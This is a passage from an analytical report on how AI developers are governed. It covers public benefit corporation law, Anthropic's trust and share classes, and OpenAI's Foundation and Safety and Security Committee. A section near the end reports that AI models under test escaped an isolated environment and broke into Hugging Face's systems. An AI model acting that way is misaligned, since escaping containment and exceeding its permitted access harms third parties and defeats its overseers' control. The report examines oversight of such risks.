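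The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers ways to change what staff and investors want. A company could pay employees in shares whose number falls if its AI causes accidents. But this would require measuring safety, which raises the difficulties that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, and such shares usually pay out after about three years, while some harms could take decades to appear. The company could instead borrow from investors who share its aims, on terms that leave it worse off if it abandons those aims. One proposal is a bond that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and another is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the company gives up those goals. The company could then pay its staff in cash. According to the chapter, it is doubtful that enough investors would accept such terms, given how much money AI developers need.

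Cash pay would also have solved only part of the board's problem in 2023. It would have removed the worry about the share sale, but employees could still have gone to Microsoft, which had jobs and computers for all of them.

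## The duty to balance profit and purpose: public benefit corporations and Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI, but they formed a for-profit company rather than copy OpenAI's nonprofit structure. They used a Delaware law that lets directors give up profit for a public benefit. In 2023 they added a trust with the right to elect some of the directors and, later, most of them. The trust is supposed to give the board a reason to use its legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit.

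### Three interests to balance

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, such as a scientific, medical or environmental one, that reaches people other than its shareholders. The board must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter.

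Anthropic's directors have to balance investors' returns against, for example, the interests of a translator who loses work to its AI model, Claude, but the statute doesn't set how much weight each gets. They may count a dollar of harm to her as heavily as a dollar of lost profit, or a tenth as heavily. If she thinks they got the balance wrong, she can't sue them, because directors of a PBC owe outsiders no duty based on the public benefit or on how the company affects them.

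Directors have done their duty to shareholders if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company is not a conflict by itself. Unless the charter provides otherwise, unconflicted directors who fail to balance the three interests are not acting in bad faith or disloyally. The company can therefore normally cover their legal costs, and its charter can free them from paying damages.

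Shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million in shares is enough when that is less than 2%. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a lawsuit then would have required about $19 billion in shares. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, the day after trading began, when about 22,500 shares would have been enough. Going public thus made the value of the required stake nearly ten thousand times smaller, but investors can use the right to seek more profit as well as more caution.

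At least every two years, the board must also send shareholders a statement on how the company has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, reports the facts and assesses its own success. A charter may require the company to publish the statement or have an outside body certify its work, but the statute requires neither.

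### How little the duty compels

If the hypothetical $1 trillion AI company released its new model, shareholders would gain an expected $19 billion and society would lose an expected $80 billion. If the company were a PBC, the statute would let its directors withhold the model and state in the minutes that shareholders would never recoup the forgone gain. A conventional board would be unwise to record that, even if it could find another lawful reason to wait.

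But the PBC's directors could also release the model on the same evidence and still comply with the statute. If they had read the safety tests, discussed the 0.1% chance of a disaster and decided that the benefits outweighed it, a shareholder who sued them would very probably lose.

Directors would breach the duty only if they did something much cruder, such as refusing to look at the safety tests or declaring that the public benefit doesn't matter. Lawsuits over balancing are so rare that nobody knows exactly what a judge would count as a breach. A company can set a stricter standard in its own charter, as OpenAI's commercial arm has done for safety questions.

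The duty probably makes the most practical difference when a company is for sale. A conventional board that has decided to sell must try to get the best price available. Under the PBC statute, the balancing duty applies to sales too, so the directors of a PBC could choose either a careful buyer offering $90 a share or a reckless one offering $100.

### What directors did with a similar permission

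More than thirty states, though not Delaware, have constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities as well as shareholders. Most of these laws date from the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita studied how directors used this freedom in *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021).

Bebchuk and his co-authors examined more than a hundred sales of companies covered by these statutes to private equity funds over two decades. Such funds often borrow heavily to buy a company and then cut its costs, so a board that cared about workers had good reason to bargain for them. The directors obtained gains for shareholders, and often for executives and themselves, but very rarely negotiated protections for anyone else. The few protections they did negotiate had little practical effect. The researchers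 thought the most likely explanation was that directors have no incentive to protect other groups beyond what helps shareholders.

The sample includes only boards that agreed to sell, so it would miss a board that turned a private equity fund away to protect its workers. The companies also fell under these laws because of where they were incorporated, whereas the founders of a PBC choose the form and warn their investors about it. Still, directors who cared much about employees would presumably have asked for something for them in more than a handful of a hundred negotiations.

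Defenders of PBCs reply that a constituency statute only permits directors to consider other groups, while a PBC's directors must balance those groups' interests and report on the result. Leo Strine, the former Delaware chief justice, argued in a 2014 essay that benefit corporation laws could put some real power behind the idea that companies should do the right thing, if enough investors supported it.

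The word "must" probably has some effect, because it prevents a chief executive from telling the board that safety is none of its business, and a director who wants to delay a product can cite it. But it barely changes the incentives that Bebchuk and his co-authors blamed, because shareholders still elect the directors and only shareholders can sue them. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it conceded that the PBC form made balancing legally permissible but did not make directors accountable to other groups or align their incentives with the public's.

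### xAI gives up the form

A company can also stop being a PBC. Elon Musk set up xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by 9 May 2024, about three months before Musk filed the lawsuit that accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning their mission. The public did not learn of the change for more than a year. According to CNBC, one of Musk's lawyers still described xAI as a benefit corporation in a court filing in May 2025.

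Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but Delaware has also made it easier to stop being a PBC. The 2017 edition of its statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), still had a section on special votes for such changes, and a PBC then needed two-thirds of the votes to give up its public benefit. Delaware repealed that requirement in 2020. Unless its charter sets a higher bar, a PBC can now leave the form like it makes any other charter amendment, with a board resolution and a majority of the votes.

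Public benefit status therefore lasts only as long as whoever controls the board and the votes remains committed to it. Musk dominated both at xAI, while Anthropic has divided them.

### Who votes for what at Anthropic

Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". It has five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Share of profits | Votes |
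|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among them |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
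| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' voting power, because their single share always carries 50.1% of the vote. Zinner reports that Anthropic's largest business partners, Amazon and Google, own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in non-voting stock, although their contracts to supply and finance its computing give them other rights.

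The trust's majority is less secure than its four of seven board seats suggest. The prospectus calls one of the four a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) summarises TechCrunch's account of this check. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported the idea a month earlier, describing the employees' stock as a tie-breaker.

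Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a board's candidates, but it exempts controlled companies. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She co-founded the company, chairs its board and is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. So a founder helps decide whether to challenge the trust's choice for the designated seat.

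### If the trustees want a costly delay

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in 2027, and its safety tests leave serious doubts. Fixing the model would take a year and cost $30 billion in revenue.

Management makes the first decision about whether to release a model. Popular AI notes that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. When Stokel-Walker asked the law scholar Kevin Frazier who has the final say over releasing a dangerous model, Frazier said he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The chief executive's decision to release or delay a model stands unless somebody intervenes, and anyone who wants to stop a release has to act quickly.

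| Who wants the delay | Who opposes it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and trustees | Public investors | Delay |
| Founders | Trustees and public investors | Delay, unless all four of the trust's directors vote to release |
| Trustees | Founders and public investors | Release, unless all four of the trust's directors vote to wait |
| Public investors | Founders and trustees | Release |

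When the founders and trustees agree, public investors can't overrule them. They can't replace any director, and a lawsuit would fail if the board had studied the tests and had no conflict of interest. They can sell their shares, but Anthropic would not need their money for some time. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales and had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic could therefore make a year of payments even if a delay made investors unwilling to buy more shares, but not many years of them, because the commitments total roughly $900 billion.

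The hardest case is when the trustees want to delay a model's release and the founders do not. The trustees can't order a delay, but they can ask their four directors to vote for one. Those directors have to use their own judgment and may refuse. The trustees can then freely replace up to three of them. If the director in the designated seat refuses, the nominating committee can ask the employees to decide whether to keep that director. If they do, that director and the three elected by the founders can vote four to three to release the model.

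Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees would have mixed interests, because many joined Anthropic out of worry about AI but also own its shares. Still, a formal vote is more orderly than the threat to resign that OpenAI's staff used to overrule their board in 2023.

The check helps the trust in one respect, because it applies only when the trust fills or empties the designated seat. If the director already in that seat agrees with the trustees, the founders and employees have no ordinary way to remove that director, and the board votes four to three for the delay. The trustees' best protection is therefore to choose that director well before any dispute, and to ask candidates what evidence would persuade them to hold back a profitable model.

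A majority of the founders decides how their share votes. If they can't form a majority, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, and public investors would then choose three directors. Those directors would still need the support of one of the trust's four to change a decision, so investors wouldn't control the board.

Even if the directors voted for the delay, a chief executive who disagreed could resign and take much of the staff along, as Sam Altman nearly did. The directors would therefore need a successor and an explanation ready.

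### Who chooses the trustees, and who can end the trust

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic wrote that serving trustees now choose new ones and are paid only for their time.

Some terms have changed since the trust began, so older descriptions can mislead. The table compares the 2023 terms, as Anthropic and its outside lawyers (Morley and colleagues) described them, with the terms reported in accounts of the prospectus.

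| | 2023 | Since the listing in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's directors | One of five at first, rising to three | Four of seven |
| Other seats | Included one for recent investors | General vote elects all three |
| New trustees | Chosen by serving trustees, who had to consult the company's directors and chief executive | Chosen by a majority of serving trustees, with advance notice to the nominating committee |
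| Length of service | One year | One year, renewable without limit |
| Ending the trust's powers against its will | A supermajority of shareholders, which grew over time | 85% of ordinary shareholders |
| Ending them by agreement | Trustees with shareholders, or with the board until the trust could elect a majority of it | The trust may withdraw if the board approves |

The supermajority was a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong. In 2023 neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said how large it was, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could together abolish the trust. The new figure largely eases that concern. Holders of a little over 15% of the ordinary shares can block a proposal to end the trust, and if unvoted shares count against the proposal, as they often do, it could fail simply because too few shareholders vote.

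The founders' control will probably end sooner than the trust. According to 凤凰网's summary, they may choose to give up their special vote ten years after the listing, and they lose it automatically once fewer than three of them remain. KSL reports that the board will then become staggered. Since the trust elects the majority, staggering mainly stops investors from replacing the other directors all at once. Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. That holder would choose most of the directors, but the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

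People outside the company have little power to enforce any of this. Under the 2023 terms, the company the trustees supervise could sue them for breaking the trust's rules, and so could groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public, although the trust exists for the benefit of humanity.

### Why insulate a board from investors

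Anthropic's argument for the trust starts from externalities. Customers, employees and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but bystanders can't. Anthropic expects AI's effects on bystanders to be extraordinarily large, both good and bad, and thinks that neither existing law nor a board that answers only to investors will protect these people well enough.

Anthropic wrote that safety and commercial success usually support each other, since it needs revenue to build the advanced models that its safety research depends on. It wanted the trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences, in which the company might otherwise put being first to market ahead of safety. The trustees could, for example, make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to test for catastrophic risks.

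The argument is sound as far as it concerns investors, but removing their influence does not give that influence to the public. Anthropic's trustees may care more about the public than its shareholders do, but the founders' 50.1% is justified by a different claim, that they are, in the prospectus's words, "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They may be, but they also own a great deal of Anthropic stock, and neither the public nor the investors can replace them if they turn out to be wrong.

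Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, the Harvard scholars who called such tensions potentially unmanageable, also point to the poor record of companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. Fortune (2026), reporting on their work, counts only three companies that have ever done so: OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. The two sides later fought over where Ben & Jerry's could sell its products and over its political activism. In 2025, Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of dismissing the ice cream company's chief executive for supporting that activism.

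Three companies are a very small sample, and the comparison with Ben & Jerry's makes the critics' case against Anthropic look stronger than it is. Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's and controlled its money and management, so the guardians of the brand's mission could protest but had no power to govern the company. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board, which hires the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had similar formal power in 2023 and are the more worrying precedent.

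### Self-selection, secrecy and an empty seat

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the structure was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", meaning the five trustees. He added that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or make people doubt the trust's independence. A group that picks its own successors can keep good values for decades, but it can also keep choosing people who are comfortable with the company.

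The trust's membership has changed quickly. Of the first five trustees, only Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and chairs the trust, remains. The other trustees in October 2026 were Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. The original five included Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, but none of the current four made a career in that field. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can hire advisers, and a former central banker may be better than a researcher at refusing a chief executive. But trustees who could not design a safety test themselves will find it hard to challenge management's interpretation of the results.

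A trustee who owns no Anthropic shares may still not be independent of the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reports. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly as a trustee. But any trustee who might want such a job later has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it. Requiring trustees to wait two or three years before joining the company would remove most of that incentive.

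Self-selection is harder to replace. If investors chose the trustees, the trust would serve no purpose, and if the founders chose them, the trust could hardly check the founders. An alternative already works in Denmark, where the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the board of the foundation that controls Carlsberg. Anthropic could let a scientific academy or a university choose one or two of the five trustees, so that those trustees would not owe their seats to anyone connected with the company.

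Secrecy was the most common complaint before the listing. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pieced together the arrangement from the company's charter, which referred to a voting agreement that the trust seemed to be part of. Neither that agreement nor the trust agreement was public, so outsiders could not rule out that the trustees had promised to elect particular people. A *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), called the trust opaque four days before the company filed its prospectus. The prospectus then disclosed much of what critics had asked for, including the check on the designated seat. That check turned out to be important, which suggests that the critics were right to ask for disclosure.

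No trustee has publicly used the trust's powers against Anthropic's management. This may mean that the company has behaved well, that the trustees have persuaded it in private or that they are reluctant to object. Their handling of the board gives some reason to doubt their willingness to act. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026 and appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May, so the trust's choices seem to have formed a majority of the board for only about a month.

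The trustees had still not filled Kreps's seat in late October. That left six directors, three of them elected by the trust. As loops notes, the charter then in force allowed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to break a tie.

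## A nonprofit in control of a company: OpenAI since 2025

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that makes ChatGPT, and owns shares in it worth close to $200 billion. This arrangement dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. At Anthropic, by contrast, trustees elect most of the directors but have no claim on the company's profits.

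### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI's first plan, announced in December 2024, would have given the nonprofit much less control. A new company would have run the business, while the nonprofit hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and OpenAI agreed to keep the new company under the nonprofit's control.

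The two attorneys general allowed the restructuring in return for 20 commitments. The table draws on the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, the coalition behind the open letter against the restructuring. The coalition still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the first plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | First plan, December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
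|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the whole business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints all directors, must consent to some actions and approves safety decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profit above investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

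According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft held about 27% of the company when the restructuring closed, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The warrant gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not published how many shares that could be or the details of the old profit caps, so outsiders can't work out whether the Foundation gave up more than it received.

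The 26% figure is still widely used but is probably out of date. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, worth roughly $190 billion.

### Special stock and the mission-only rule

Dilution of this kind does not reduce the Foundation's control, which comes from a separate class of shares called Class N. While the Foundation holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors. In its memorandum with OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office (2025) lists six actions for which the company needs the Foundation's written approval:

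- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- changing its mission
- selling itself or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that carry a vote on directors, with an exception for some acquisitions
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its Class N rights. He cannot veto any of these, so if he thought a sale betrayed the mission, he would have three weeks to persuade the Foundation's directors or go to court.

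The company does not need the Foundation's consent for most decisions, including those on prices, budgets, hiring and the size of the next training run. If the Foundation's board dislikes such a decision, its main remedy is to replace the company directors who made it. In these decisions, the company's directors balance profit and purpose like those of any other Delaware public benefit corporation.

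On safety and security issues, however, the directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Suppose a new model would earn $20 billion but testers have doubts about its safety. The directors must not consider the shareholders' gain, but they could still argue that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission, and nobody outside the boardroom could tell which reason had decided the matter.

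OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. If OpenAI opposed a bill that required safety tests, its directors might treat the decision as a safety matter or as ordinary business. The rule would bind them only if they treated it as a safety matter.

### From a safety test to a release

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it wrote for itself, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In Stokel-Walker's account, the Safety Advisory Group, a team inside the company, first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough. After that, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require further safeguards or stop the release.

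It is unclear whether a model can be released if the committee does nothing. The memorandum gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety, which suggests that a release needs its prior approval. It also describes an authority to halt releases, which sounds more like a veto that the committee has to choose to use. If the committee were too busy or badly informed to act, its inaction would block a release under the first arrangement but allow it under the second. The contract that settles the question is not public, and neither is the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers.

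Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. The other original members, according to The Decoder, were Adam D'Angelo of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", as reported in Fortune (2025). This is a large remit for four people with other jobs, ranging from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health.

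The framework they work with has gaps. It dates from April 2025, so it mentions neither the separate company nor the committee's power to halt a release. It also left the safeguards for models in its most dangerous category, "critical", to a later update. By early September 2026 OpenAI had rated a model called Astra critical for its hacking abilities, and Not For Private Gain found that the update had still not appeared. OpenAI had promised the update in August and paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could meet stricter security standards. In the meantime, the committee had to judge safeguards that the company was still devising.

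### Kolter's two delays

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said that on other occasions its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed the model. He reported no pushback from the company.

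His mention of a final review suggests that the committee looks at models routinely, whatever the contract requires. But the testimony doesn't include which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Without those details, two formal requests in about twenty months are hard to interpret. Even a committee that never asked for a delay might be inattentive, or it might supervise a company that tests its models thoroughly.

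The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Altman and his colleagues may accept the committee's judgment, or the committee may have asked only for delays that mattered little to them. The real test would be a long delay to a profitable model that Altman badly wanted to release, and there is no public record of one.

OpenAI also delays models on its own initiative. In late September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to worries that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Such decisions make the committee's influence harder to measure, because managers may hold a model back when they expect the committee to object, but they might also have done so without a committee.

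### Nine directors on both boards

As of autumn 2026, the Foundation has eleven directors. Nine of them make up the company's board. The other two, Kolter and Paul Christiano, who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, sit only on the Foundation's board.

This overlap weakens the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors. Suppose the company's nine directors unanimously approve a release that Kolter and Christiano consider reckless. If all eleven Foundation directors vote, removing a director takes six votes, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four of the nine to dismiss someone for a decision all nine had approved.

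The committee has a similar problem. Its chair must stay off the company's board, but D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sit on both. If all three are still members, company directors outnumber independent members three to two on the committee that is supposed to check the company.

OpenAI says it kept the boards nearly identical "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make sure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The overlap does give the nonprofit's directors direct access to the company's board papers, which matters because in 2023 the nonprofit's directors complained that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them. But Kolter has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and committees and to receive the same information as its directors, without owing the company's shareholders anything. The Foundation could get the information it needs through more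 observers like him. The Danish evidence on managerial distance also points towards separate boards, at least for supervising a company's financial performance.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals would have. She worries about directors who serve on both boards, though, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

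The memorandum's remedy is an annual training course on the directors' duties to each board, taught by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. A course can remind directors which board they are sitting on, but it can't do much to change the judgment of a director who honestly believes that whatever helps the company helps humanity.

Separate boards would not remove every financial motive either, because the Foundation is a large shareholder. If a six-month delay lowered OpenAI's value by $20 billion, the Foundation's 22% would lose about $4.4 billion. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, partly on curing diseases. A conscientious director might well think about the research that the lost money could have funded. The memorandum requires the committee to ignore stockholders' financial interests, but this stockholder is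 a charity whose grants serve the same mission. The warrant is another reason to hurry, because it pays out only if the share price grows enormously within 15 years.

### Directors' other businesses

In July 2026 the Foundation added two bank chief executives to both boards: David Vélez, the founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY. It praised their experience of leading large institutions through technological change. Both banks are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain lists six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, all of whom sit on both boards.

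| Director | Business tie |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Investments in companies that deal with OpenAI, including the fusion power company Helion |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose chatbot platform is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
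| David Vélez | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Runs BNY, a customer |

OpenAI promised that most of the company's directors would be independent. If these ties disqualified a director, only three of the nine would qualify. But the memorandum lets the company's board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment. In *Our structure*, which predates the July appointments, OpenAI described every director except Altman as independent.

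Some of the ties are much weaker than others. A six-month delay in getting a new model would barely affect BNY, and a bank has good reason to want its AI supplier to be careful. Altman's interests are larger. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the company published about a year after the restructuring, puts his stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also cites a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all own shares. A director who owns part of a supplier gains when OpenAI buys more computing power, and so has a private reason to want it to grow quickly. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells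 shares to the public.

### Christiano joins the Foundation's board

Christiano, appointed a director on 9 September 2026, came from a different background. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit research centre and worked on AI testing for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He remains a government adviser but will recuse himself in that role from matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

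In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable, and says that joining the board neither endorses nor criticizes OpenAI's practices. Few companies give someone with these views a seat on the committee that can stop their products. But he has only one of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board, and he needs the support of other members on the committee.

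His arrival met OpenAI's promise to appoint a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests this was a publicity move after a summer of bad news. The motive matters less than how OpenAI kept the promise. OpenAI had said in *Our structure* that a second Foundation director would "transition" off the company's board, and the memorandum refers to "at least one current" director. The Foundation brought in a newcomer instead, so nobody left the company's board. That plainly satisfies Delaware's version, which calls for at least two directors who don't serve on the company's board, and probably California's too. But if one of the nine had also stepped down from the company's board, the Foundation would now have three independent directors.

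Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can't yet judge his committee that way, because most of what they know about its decisions comes from a few sentences of testimony.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

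OpenAI (2026) said that the committee would oversee its review of the incident and that the company was regularly briefing the committee on new controls and their effects. The committee's role before then is not public, including whether anyone had warned it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that stopping them "was not required". Either staff told the committee and it allowed the tests to go on, or they didn't and its oversight depended on their judgment of what was worth reporting. Directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell ended up in court partly because nobody was required to tell them about listeria.

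The incident also shows the limits of a check just before release. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee that reviewed only finished products would not have seen it. The committee's formal remit also covers the safety of "model development", which would have let it set conditions for internal tests, but there is no public sign that it had done so before July.

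Part-time directors could hardly follow such tests without help. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and in September Not For Private Gain found no evidence that any of its staff worked on supervising the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because a committee of the Foundation can overrule the company on safety. The company must also give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. The board could therefore give the committee its own staff at any time.

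### The regulators' response

When Bonta accepted the restructuring in October 2025, he said his office had won concessions that ensured "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). By early September 2026 he had opened a formal investigation of the incident. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November.

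Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic and Meta have had incidents of the same general kind, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's the most serious.

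Bonta supervises the Foundation as a charity and has a signed agreement with it, but his suit is about nuisance and deception, so he can win it without proving that any director neglected the mission. That is probably the easier route, because a court can decide whether a company endangered the public or misled its customers much more readily than whether nine directors considered only humanity's interests. The memorandum also gives his office limited help with the harder question. It provides for regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and lets the office hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a sale or a change of control, but it has no similar provision for judging whether a model is safe.

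The remedy would also reduce the Foundation's assets, which Bonta is responsible for protecting. If OpenAI had to give up $1 billion in profits, the Foundation would bear about $220 million of the loss through its shares.

Other officials have mostly asked for information. Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that its report on the incident left out important details, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their safety incidents.

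### An audit by critics

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's progress on all 20 commitments. Lawyers and advocates at Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote its report. They opposed the restructuring and still call it "a major loss for the public".

| Rating | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N shares; the committee can halt releases |
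| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee's contractual approval right; the directors' annual training |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Audit, pay and nominating committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director on the Foundation's board alone; the first annual report on the mission |

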